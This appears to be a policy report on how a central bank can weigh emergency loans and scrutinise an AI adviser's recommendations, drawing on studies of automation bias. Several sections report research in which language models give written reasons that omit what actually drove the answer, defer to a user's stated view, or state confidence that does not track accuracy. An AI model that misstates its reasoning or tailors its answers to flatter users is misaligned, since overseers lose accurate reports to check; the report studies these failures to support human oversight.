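Moral hazard raises the cost of lending even if the borrower is solvent, because other banks see the rescue and may take more risk. If that added risk costs another $1 billion, the threshold becomes (6 + 1) / (6 + R). It rises from 60 to 70 percent with R at $4 billion, but only from 17 to 19 percent with R at $30 billion. Goodhart accepts that a central bank has to weigh riskier behaviour later against panic now, but he rejects the view that moral hazard always matters most. The central bank can reduce moral hazard by making sure that shareholders bear losses and the responsible managers go. In a story Goodhart admits is apocryphal, the head of a large bank asked Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Fed, how he would respond to a request for a rescue, and Volcker said he would be happy to discuss it with the man's successor.

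Stigma, the fear that borrowing signals weakness, affects the probability and the size of the loan. Banks with this fear delay asking, so those that do ask are likely to be in worse shape. If news of the loan gets out, it may also frighten more depositors. In the invented case, another $5 billion of withdrawals would raise the bank's need to $25 billion, but its collateral supports only $21 billion. Goodhart and Lastra, in *Lender of Last Resort and Moral Hazard*, argue that strict penalties can make emergency lending unworkable. They propose that the central bank wait until the loan has been in place for a time before disclosing it or applying penalties.

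The $6 billion also mixes two kinds of cost. The $2.8 billion is value that nobody gets back. The $3.2 billion is a loss to the central bank, but depositors who withdrew the borrowed money are better off by the same amount. König and colleagues count such a transfer as a cost to society only to the extent that raising public money does damage, for example through taxes that discourage work. If each dollar of public money does 30 cents of damage, the $3.2 billion counts as $0.96 billion, and lending to an insolvent bank costs $3.76 billion. With R at $4 billion, counting the losses this way lowers the threshold from 60 percent to 48, so officials should lend at a true probability of 50 percent.

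### Why officials should set the costs

R is the most disputed number in the calculation. The best evidence that it can be large comes from emergency lending during the Great Depression, when the Atlanta Fed lent generously to troubled banks and the St. Louis Fed did not. *Bank Failures* (2026) reports a comparison of the two by Richardson and Troost, who found that banks in Atlanta's territory had significantly fewer suspensions and recovered faster, particularly in the panic of 1930. But the same paper argues that banking crises usually begin with real losses, and it cites a study by Baron and colleagues in which even aggressive liquidity support typically raised the value of bank shares only modestly and briefly. That is a reason to expect a low probability of solvency. Neither finding gives a dollar figure for refusing a particular bank.

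Officials may also need time to learn R. *The Role of Liquidity Standards in Optimal Lending of Last Resort Policies* (Santos and Suarez, 2013) presents an early version of a model in which the central bank uses the time to find out how far a failure would spread. Suppose officials think R is equally likely to be $4 billion or $30 billion. The average is $17 billion, which gives a threshold of 26 percent, so they should lend if the true probability that the bank is solvent is 50 percent. Learning the correct value of R would save them $1 billion half of the time, so it is worth $0.5 billion. Learning whether the bank is solvent is worth $3 billion, so in this case they should examine the bank first.

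Officials don't have to agree on an exact figure for R. At a probability of 50 percent, lending is cheaper whenever R is above $6 billion, so an official who estimates R at $10 billion and one who estimates it at $30 billion can agree to lend. At the adviser's 75 percent, the break-even value is only $2 billion. The adviser's overconfidence therefore changes the decision only if R is between $2 billion and $6 billion.

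An AI adviser can help estimate parts of R, such as how much other banks have lent to the borrower. But R also depends on how much harm to a failed bank's customers would justify a given risk to taxpayers, and data about banks can't settle that. Goodhart observes that the government pays in a large crisis, so it will decide who bears the losses. R is also very hard to check afterwards, because officials never see how a refused bank would have fared with a loan.

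If officials ask only for a recommendation, the AI system's answer will still imply a value for R. A recommendation to lend at 50 percent makes sense under this rule only if refusing a solvent bank would cost more than $6 billion. A model trained on past decisions may have learned the value earlier officials acted on, which an official reading the advice could not see. It is safer for officials to ask for the probability alone and to write down their range for R before they see it. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose the R that justifies the loan they already want to make.

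## Questioning the advice and its stated confidence

Suppose a bank asks in the evening to borrow against $10 billion of loans on office buildings. An AI adviser recommends a 30 percent haircut, which would allow a loan of $7 billion, with 90 percent stated confidence. Officials have until morning to decide whether they can defend that haircut. Nobody appears to have tested how well an AI system can justify a haircut in a real emergency, so the evidence comes from exam questions, mathematics problems and invented financial files.

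### Three kinds of opacity

Officials may be unable to follow the calculation, because a neural network computes its answer through billions of small sums. A language model also gives reasons, but those may not be what produced the haircut. The vendor may also keep secret how it built the model. Danielsson notes that this is partly true even of open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves, because the developers release the finished model but not the training data or process.

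When officials must decide on a loan by morning, the written reasons matter most. They can approve a haircut without understanding the network if appraisals and recent sales support the figure. They can't get training data from a vendor overnight, and Danielsson argues that forcing vendors to open their models would make them less competitive and easier to attack. But the written reasons arrive with the advice and already read like a justification, so a tired official may paste them into the memo that records the decision. Danielsson calls a model's after-the-fact explanations "partial and often incorrect and misleading".

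### Scores and what-if questions

Feature attribution scores each input by how much it moved the result. One common method, which uses Shapley values from game theory, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change each one makes.

Suppose a statistical model recommended the haircut. Unknown to officials, it starts at 20 percent for office loans and adds 10 points only if more than 15 percent of the space is vacant and the appraisals are over a year old. Both are true of this pool, so the haircut is 30 percent. If the inputs are considered one at a time, the first changes nothing and the second adds 10 points, so averaging over both orders gives each a score of 5. These scores correctly add up to 10, but an official who sees "old appraisals: 5 points" might expect that new appraisals confirming the old values would cut the haircut to 25 percent. They would actually cut it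 to 20 percent, which raises the loan to $8 billion. The scores also can't show whether the vacancy figure is true.

Officials can avoid that mistake by asking a counterfactual question, namely what change would bring the haircut down to 20 percent. They change one input at a time and rerun the model, and would find that new appraisals are enough. But this method fails if the model adds the 10 points when *either* condition is true. Changing only the appraisals or only the vacancy rate would then leave the haircut at 30 percent, so both would look irrelevant. Officials therefore need to change inputs in pairs as well. They should ignore combinations that make no sense, such as a half-empty building with record rental income, because the model's training data probably included no such case.

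The same check works on a language model, provided that officials change the file itself and ask again in a fresh session. If they only ask the model what would alter the haircut, its answer may be no more reliable than the first. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with their own statements, describes a good version of the test, which is to change the factor that was decisive according to the model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes as that reasoning implied.

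### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

A language model might write that the haircut is 30 percent because many offices are vacant and the appraisals are old. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the process behind the answer. According to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), an explanation can be unfaithful by including a reason that played no part in the answer or by omitting one that did. Here the omitted reason might be a letter in the file from the borrower's lawyer, saying that a respected valuer considers 30 percent appropriate.

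Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested for omissions of this kind in 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. When the hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, the models switched to it in about a third of runs. Another language model judged that the working acknowledged the hint's influence in 54 percent of these cases. Under a looser method that counted any mention of the expert, the figure was 97 percent. The gap suggests that models often mention an expert's view in passing and then present the conclusion as if they had reached it independently.

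Across all the hints, the admission rate ranged from 40 to 90 percent between models, and model size did not explain the difference. By Young's keyword count, about 88 percent of the workings referred to the hint, but only 29 percent of the final answers did. Officials should therefore get the working from the vendor if they can, because the final answer may not mention the valuer.

Even a model's full working doesn't show which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small models solve mathematics problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step to see how often it reached the same answer. In one solution, the model looked for its own mistake in two steps that read almost alike, but one made no difference and the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. More capable language models,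 asked to pick out the important steps from the text, did better than a simple baseline but far worse than was possible. An official reading three pages of working about office loans would probably also struggle to tell which steps mattered.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists some quick tests from earlier research. One is to ask for the answer without any reasoning and see whether it changes. Another is to insert an error into the working, for example by changing the vacancy rate from 25 percent to 5, and let the model continue from there. If the haircut stays at 30 percent, the model may not have used the working to reach it, though it may also have noticed and corrected the error.

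A model's stated reasons can be good even if they don't reflect how it reached its answer. If a quarter of the offices really are empty, that supports a large haircut no matter how the model arrived at it. Officials can use the written reasons as a list of claims to check, but not as evidence that nothing else influenced the answer.

### Agreement with the person asking

An official who writes "we think 15 percent is enough, do you agree?" may get a lower recommended haircut than one who only sends the file. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, cites research published in 2024 that found models often give in to a user's mistaken premise even when they have the correct knowledge, and then write plausible reasons for doing so. Young's evidence about the professor is more recent, but the professor is a third party, not the user. Kazinnik and Sinclair's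 simulated Fed committee also gave way a little to a president's public demand.

Officials can measure this effect on their own case by asking three times in fresh sessions, once neutrally, once saying they favour 15 percent and once saying they favour 45. If the answers are 30, 22 and 38 percent, the wording alone accounts for a $1.6 billion difference in lending. The simplest precaution is for officials not to state their own view when they ask.

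### What 90 percent confidence refers to

Officials need to know which claim the 90 percent applies to before they ask whether it is accurate. It might be the probability that the central bank's rules set a 30 percent haircut, or the probability that the loans would sell for at least $7 billion within three months. Only the second is a forecast about losses, and officials can check it later.

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models to answer 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. They graded the models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. An answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each scored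 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question.

Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25 percent confidence. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because a perfectly calibrated model that is right 70 percent of the time and always states 70 percent would score 0.21. But a perfectly calibrated model can never score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 does show bad calibration. It was one of the newer models in the test, so officials can't assume that a recent model states its confidence well.

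A model's stated confidence is least reliable on hard questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that got 16 to 29 percent of a difficult test right overstated their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points on average. These were weak models, but a stronger one could be similarly overconfident in an unfamiliar crisis. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) offers the explanation that a language model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

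*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the test closest to valuing collateral. Six leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, answered 41 questions about invented financial files. Given only the relevant documents, they were right 83 to 89 percent of the time. When Sánchez added irrelevant ones, accuracy fell to between 68 and 81 percent, and on questions that required five linked look-ups it ranged from 38 to 71 percent. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The test is small, two of its questions were defective, and some of its conclusions depend on how strictly the answers are graded. Despite these limits, the remedy of checking the document behind each claim, instead of relying on the stated confidence, is sensible. For the office loans, someone can compare the vacancy rate with the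 list of tenants in a few minutes.

A model may contain a more accurate measure of its confidence than the figure it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal that tracked accuracy well but was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Adjusting the stated figure to match the signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold. A central bank could try this on an open-weight model it runs itself, but would need the vendor's help with a closed one.

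### What a second model adds

Officials could also ask another model. Suppose two models each predict whether the office loans would sell for at least $7 billion, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of cases. If their errors are fully correlated, the second model is wrong whenever the first is, so both are wrong in 10 percent of cases and the second prediction adds no information. The middle row of the table uses a correlation of 0.39.

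| Errors | Both wrong | Models disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 18% | 98.8% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 4.5% | 11% | 94.9% |
| Fully correlated | 10% | 0% | 90% |

That correlation comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. By a standard formula, nine opinions with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

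More accurate models do not solve the problem, because their errors coincide more, even between models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. Forecasting errors may be correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, but that figure is probably inflated because each error is calculated by subtracting the same outcome from each forecast. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would therefore have errors with a correlation of 1.

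Majority votes have done poorly as a result. On questions about Colombian law, 15 models voting together were right 84 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. For 98 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026)). In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of 12 models on medical questions only matched the best one, at ten times the cost. Matching the best model is still useful to officials who don't know in advance which model is best at valuing office loans. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that committees of dissimilar models kept the correlation low enough for voting to help.

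The choice of the second model therefore matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how much their answers shared patterns that a file-compression program could exploit. The least similar pairs had about half as much above-chance shared failure as the most similar pairs. Similarity in the meaning of their answers made almost no difference. A central bank could run such a comparison before a crisis, ideally with its own test cases on collateral.

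### When the bank and the central bank use the same model

The bank may have used an AI system to value the office loans before it applied. If the central bank's adviser runs on the same model, its 30 percent haircut is closer to a repeat of the bank's valuation than a check on it. This problem is called model monoculture, in which many institutions depend on the same few AI models and so make the same errors. Danielsson warns that when every institution reports the same picture, the agreement "is read as evidence". Danielsson and Uthemann add that an authority that uses the same model as the firms may notice a weakness only after the crisis has happened.

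The shared error could also set off a fire sale. If other banks' models mark down office loans on the same night, the pool could sell for far less than $7 billion, and two valuations based on an orderly sale would both be wrong.

Danielsson and Uthemann recommend consulting several suppliers, whose models should have been trained on different data. This is difficult because few companies build leading models, and Danielsson points out that open-weight models are trained on much the same data as closed ones. Financial data also come from a handful of firms, such as Bloomberg and LSEG, so two models may rely on the same faulty price. For the office loans, a surveyor who has visited the buildings, or the price of a similar pool that sold last month, would probably provide a better check than another language model.

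### The reply that human experts are no better

A surveyor's reasons may be unreliable too. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers choosing between identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen for quality, and none of them mentioned the position. Similarly, the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can change a language model's answer without appearing in the reasons it gives.

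This is a good argument against holding AI to a standard that no adviser meets, but it doesn't justify trusting the AI system's explanation, since officials shouldn't put much weight on the surveyor's either without checking it. People may make more varied mistakes than AI systems do. Kohli estimated that the human judges were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent opinions and the models to 2.2 to 2.5, although the comparison favours people because the majority human view defined the right answer. However, officials can rerun an AI system twenty times with different facts, whereas a surveyor can't forget having seen the file.

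### Questions to put to the adviser

Officials can ask an AI adviser most of these questions within an hour, and should test its answers by rerunning the adviser where possible. If they decide not to use the advice, they can apply the central bank's usual haircut for such loans, or count the pool as worth nothing until somebody has valued it.

| Question | Set the advice aside if |
|---|---|
| Which document supports each figure? | A figure that affects the haircut has no source, or the source gives a different number |
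| Which fact matters most, and what happens if it changes? | Officials change that fact in the file and the haircut doesn't move as the explanation implied |
| What is the haircut in a fresh session, with no hint of what officials think? | The answers differ by enough to change the decision to lend |
| What would make 30 percent too low? | The answer omits a serious problem that is in the file, such as another lender's claim on the loans |
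| Which model and price data did the borrower use? | They are the same as the adviser's, and no independent valuation or recent sale supports the figure |
| What event does the 90 percent refer to, and how often have such forecasts been right? | The case for the loan depends on the 90 percent, and the adviser has no track record on similar collateral |

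## Keeping independent judgement under time pressure

An official who knows which questions to ask an AI adviser can still approve its recommendation at two in the morning without asking any. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, or to miss problems the system did not flag. The experiments described below come mostly from simulated flying and medicine. None involved central bankers or an emergency loan, so their results apply only partly to a committee deciding overnight.

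### Two errors and a measure of good reliance

Suppose an AI adviser values a bank's collateral at $28 billion and recommends a loan. If the valuation is wrong and officials accept it without checking the custodian's prices, they make a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice. They make an omission error if they miss another lender's claim on some of the pledged bonds because the adviser didn't mention it and nobody checked.

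Officials have good reason to accept the adviser's valuation if they have compared it with the custodian's prices or know that the adviser has valued thousands of similar bonds correctly, even if the valuation later proves wrong.

Good reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so measuring it takes two percentages. The informative cases are those where officials and the adviser initially disagree. Suppose two committees each write down a yes-or-no view on the same 100 past cases before seeing the advice. Both disagree with the adviser on the same 40, and the adviser is right in 30 of them.

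| | Accepts correct advice | Rejects wrong advice | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting committee | 27 of 30 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 31 of 40 |
| Sceptical committee | 12 of 30 (40%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 21 of 40 |

The trusting committee follows wrong advice six times as often as the sceptical one, but it makes ten more correct decisions. The sceptical committee would do better only if following wrong advice did more than three times as much damage as rejecting correct advice. Officials have no general reason to expect that, because refusing to lend to a solvent bank does the same damage whether they followed a wrong recommendation to refuse or rejected a correct one to lend.

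Counting how often officials follow the AI's advice is a better measure of their reliance on it than asking how much they trust it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway.

### What people do when the advice is wrong

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some students had a computer aid that flagged most of the events they had to respond to. These students missed 41 percent of the events the aid failed to flag, while students without an aid missed 3 percent of the same events. Some also followed the aid when reliable instruments contradicted it. If a central bank uses AI to summarise a borrower's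 file, officials may similarly stop looking for problems the summary leaves out.

Medical researchers later found similar commission errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of studies in which clinicians dropped a correct judgement for wrong computer advice in 6 to 11 percent of cases, and a pooled analysis in which wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect judgement by 26 percent.

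Recent trials with language models mostly use written cases. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

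Training didn't fully protect these physicians from bad AI advice. But the trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing three pieces of good advice rather than from being misled by three pieces of bad advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested thirteen Spanish family doctors in 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant on screen and some without. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56 percent of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it did so 39 percent of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled them. Doctors would therefore have made most of these errors without the assistant, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance (p =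 0.09). Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed a correct diagnosis from 62 to 75 percent. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

Evidence from real practice is more reassuring, but hard to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report on the patient with those of doctors who hadn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, so the doctors had apparently not copied the chatbot's conclusions. This result doesn't show whether they used its reports wisely or ignored them.

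### When people ignore good advice

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Access did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access missed most of the possible benefit, perhaps because some rejected good answers and others did not know how to ask for them.

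Several of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 that compared its view with the clinician's and criticised both. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested it with 70 clinicians on the same cases. Clinicians scored 75 percent without AI, 82 percent when they answered first and then saw the AI's view, and 85 percent when they saw the AI's view first. Among those who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases and fell in 8 percent. Practice may partly explain the better results, since far fewer of these clinicians were new to generative AI.

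People also tend to hold on to their own opinions when the advice comes from another person. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way towards another person's estimate, although moving halfway would generally have been rational. A committee of senior central bankers could easily do the same, particularly if the recommendation is unwelcome. On the morning of SVB's run, for example, a warning to start transferring collateral at once might have looked alarmist.

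### Time pressure and experience

In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, 28 pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimates on screen. In each round they judged half the images under a ten-second countdown. About half of the AI's estimates were very accurate, and many of the rest were badly wrong.

The AI estimates reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample is above or below 25 percent, the minimum for a common genetic test. Participants changed their answer to that question to match the AI's 67 times, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. The wrong changes were about 7 percent of all judgements. Advice can improve the average estimate and still make yes-or-no decisions worse, which is a warning for officials who compare an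 estimate with a lending threshold. Some of the 38 errors may have occurred only because people changed their minds after two weeks, since no group repeated the task without AI.

There were 19 wrong switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in those cases was larger with it, at 27.8 points instead of 19.4. Across all images, participants moved 54 percent of the way towards the AI estimate under the countdown and 48 percent without it. This small difference can change a decision near a threshold. If an official puts the chance of solvency at 40 percent and the adviser puts it at 80, moving 48 percent of the way gives 59 percent and moving 54 percent gives 62. With a lending threshold of 60 percent, the official would refuse to lend in the first case and lend in the second.

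Other studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite have mixed findings on whether time pressure increases reliance on automation. A two-hour deadline also differs from a ten-second limit because it leaves time to telephone a custodian. Some of the committee's checks, however, take weeks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify, and a bank's loan book is very hard to verify overnight.

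Experience helps people keep their own judgement when using AI. More experienced pathology staff relied less on the AI system. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a *Nature Medicine* study of nearly 800 people in which wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's accuracy in diagnosing skin conditions by about 21 percent. Physicians' accuracy held steady, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than physicians did. But few central bankers have much experience of emergency lending decisions. Danielsson notes in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes a Central Banker* that a typical central banker may face a financial crisis only once in a career. A committee of senior officials deciding on emergency lending may therefore respond to wrong AI advice more like the medical students than the physicians.

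The largest gap in this evidence is that a wrong answer in these simulations could not harm a patient or end a career. Fear of blame might make a committee check more carefully, or make it prefer a recommendation that it can later use to justify its decision.

### Whether success makes advice impossible to refuse

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the danger grows over years. An AI system does simple, repetitive tasks well, so managers trust it with harder ones, especially if it costs less than staff. Eventually crisis decisions depend on its analysis, which uses a picture of the financial system that officials may not understand. It then presents them with one option that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous. Officials can still formally refuse, but they have no other analysis to base a refusal on. By then, switching the system off might also be too dangerous.

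This is a prediction, which Danielsson and Uthemann support with examples such as computers that land aeroplanes, but they have no data on central banks. Danielsson adds that junior central bankers were already using ChatGPT for policy work in 2023, and that senior officials may be the last to learn how widespread this is. But judging by OMFIF's survey, dependence on AI had not gone far by 2025.

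The first step in the argument, that early success builds trust, has some experimental support. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. The result is consistent with early success building trust but doesn't prove it, because no group saw the wrong suggestions without first seeing the ten correct ones.

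Aldasoro and Desai sensibly advise starting with low-risk tasks, but Danielsson and Uthemann expect misplaced trust to begin this way. A thousand correct reports of a bank's cash balance are very little evidence of whether the same adviser can judge solvency. A central bank should therefore keep a separate record for each task and extend trust from one task to another only after testing.

### Losing the skill to disagree

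Officials can refuse advice only if somebody can still do the work without it. The best field evidence that AI erodes this ability comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find growths that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the change and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

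The evidence that relying on AI erodes skill is weaker for reasoning tasks. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports that many of the warnings about lost diagnostic skill come from opinion pieces and surveys. Unlike clinicians, who diagnose patients routinely, central bank officials rarely practise emergency lending, so they can lose only the related skills they use regularly, such as valuing loans and reading a bank's accounts.

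Losing staff may matter more. Danielsson expects central banks to use AI alongside their employees at first, and later to replace some of them as the banks come to value its better decisions and lower costs. If those employees valued loan books by hand, the bank loses both an immediate check on the AI adviser and the people who would have become its senior crisis staff. The FDIC's staff shortage before Signature Bank failed shows how vacancies can weaken supervision even without AI. A simple precaution is to have a few people value some loan books without AI each month and compare their results with the adviser's.

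### What countermeasures achieve

The most obvious safeguard is for officials to record their own judgement before they see the advice. In the *Nature Medicine* study, people, even physicians, deferred more when they saw the AI recommendation first. However, Everett and colleagues found that answering first did not improve accuracy. Clinicians who saw the AI's advice first did slightly better overall, though that difference could be due to chance. They did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

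These results are compatible. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI system alone scored higher than clinicians without it, so deferring to it usually helped. Answering first seems to make people rely less on advice, whether or not it is correct. *Who Goes First?* (Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) found this directly in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists examining X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI system's advice agreed with it less, both when it was right and when it was wrong. A central bank with no evidence that its AI adviser judges emergency loans better than its officials do should have the officials answer first, and reconsider that rule if such evidence appears.

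Clinicians in Everett and colleagues' study spent about a minute more on a case of ten to eleven minutes when they answered before seeing the AI's advice, or a minute and a half more excluding participants who had not followed instructions. The same share of a two-hour decision would be 11 to 18 minutes.

The trial by Everett and colleagues gives officials another reason to keep their own view out of the prompt. The researchers told the AI system to ignore the clinician's diagnoses, but in a sample of cases its own list included all three 48 percent of the time when it had seen them and 3 percent of the time when it hadn't.

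Once the committee and the AI have made separate judgements, officials can combine them by a rule instead of negotiating a compromise. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. If the committee's average estimate of the chance of solvency is 40 percent and the AI's is 75 percent, equal weights give 57.5 percent. Officials should fix the weights before they see the advice, as with their range for the cost of refusal.

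A warning attached to the advice can also work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one on 72 AI-trained physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on three other models' ratings. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The light gave them new information as well as a reason to pay attention. It would help less with an error that all the models shared, and Kohli found that models often share errors.

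Showing officials the AI adviser's confidence is riskier. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that high confidence scores led 28 healthcare professionals to rely too much on the system and made their diagnoses less accurate. Low scores made them slower and more cautious. Officials should probably see the adviser's confidence only after writing down their own.

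Delaying the AI's recommendation forces people to think while they wait. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2021 finding that users often deferred to AI suggestions, even wrong ones, unless the software made them stop and review. Officials lose little time if they read the evidence during the delay, but waiting ten minutes at a blank screen would waste time in a run.

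The adviser can also supply evidence without a recommendation. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) gave people simulated AI help with choices about nutrition. Explanations improved their choices with or without a recommendation, but people learned only when the recommendation was left out. Withholding the recommendation may therefore also slow the loss of skill. It doesn't prevent omission errors, because an adviser that selects the evidence can still leave out the other lender's claim.

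Research on groups without AI gives qualified support for assigning a dissenter. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one playing the role. The chair should therefore read the written judgements, ask whoever disagrees most to argue the dissenting case, and assign a dissenter only if nobody disagrees.

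### A procedure for a two-hour decision

Suppose a bank asks for $20 billion at 10 p.m. and needs an answer by midnight. The timings below are a starting point to test in rehearsal, because the experiments support the order of the steps more than how long each one takes.

| Minutes | Decision-makers | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Set the lending threshold and the default if time runs out | Start moving collateral, and give the adviser the file without anyone's opinion |
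| 10–40 | Read the evidence, with no recommendation | Work through a fixed checklist for anything the adviser left out |
| 40–50 | Write down, separately, the chance of solvency, a decision and the fact most likely to change it | Collect the notes before discussion starts |
| 50–60 | Open the adviser's recommendation and compare | List the facts that explain any difference |
| 60–90 | Hear the strongest case against the leading option | Check those facts with the custodian, other lenders or payment records |
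| 90–105 | Revise the estimates in writing, with a reason for each change | Prepare the loan documents and the announcement |
| 105–120 | Decide | Carry out the decision |

The staff checklist should come from past failures and the central bank's own rules. If the adviser writes it that night, the checklist may leave out the same things as the summary.

The committee can use the comparison at minute 50 to decide how to spend the next half hour. If both estimates of solvency are above the lending threshold, it can spend the time on the size and terms of the loan, or lend early. If the threshold lies between the estimates, staff should check whichever fact explains most of the difference. When the estimates agree, the dissenter should ask what information was missing from both.

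Officials who change their minds should name the document or argument that persuaded them, such as a custodian's confirmation of the adviser's figure. It is not enough that the adviser was more confident.

If the bank's cash will run out at 11 p.m., the committee can't finish in time, but it could make a small, well-secured loan to keep the bank going until midnight and carry on with the remaining steps. Where the lending threshold is low, such a loan is also a better default than automatic refusal if time runs out.

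## How much of the response to automate in advance

In a crisis, the committee may not have two hours to complete the procedure. SVB's customers asked for a quarter of its deposits in about eight hours, and investors who use AI might move faster. A central bank can save time by settling some questions in advance. At the extreme, it can let software lend without human approval. The evidence on how much to automate consists of a theoretical model, an intervention in the British bond market in 2022 and a good deal of expert opinion. Nobody appears to have tested an emergency facility run by an AI system.

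### The case that people are too slow

Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises that once took days or weeks to take minutes or hours. The first bank to sell in a crisis gets the best price, so a fast AI system has a strong reason to sell at once. If all the AI systems hold their assets instead, they absorb the shock and the crisis never starts. One central bank that was already testing AI for market monitoring told OMFIF that it also feared money could vanish from markets in minutes instead of days.

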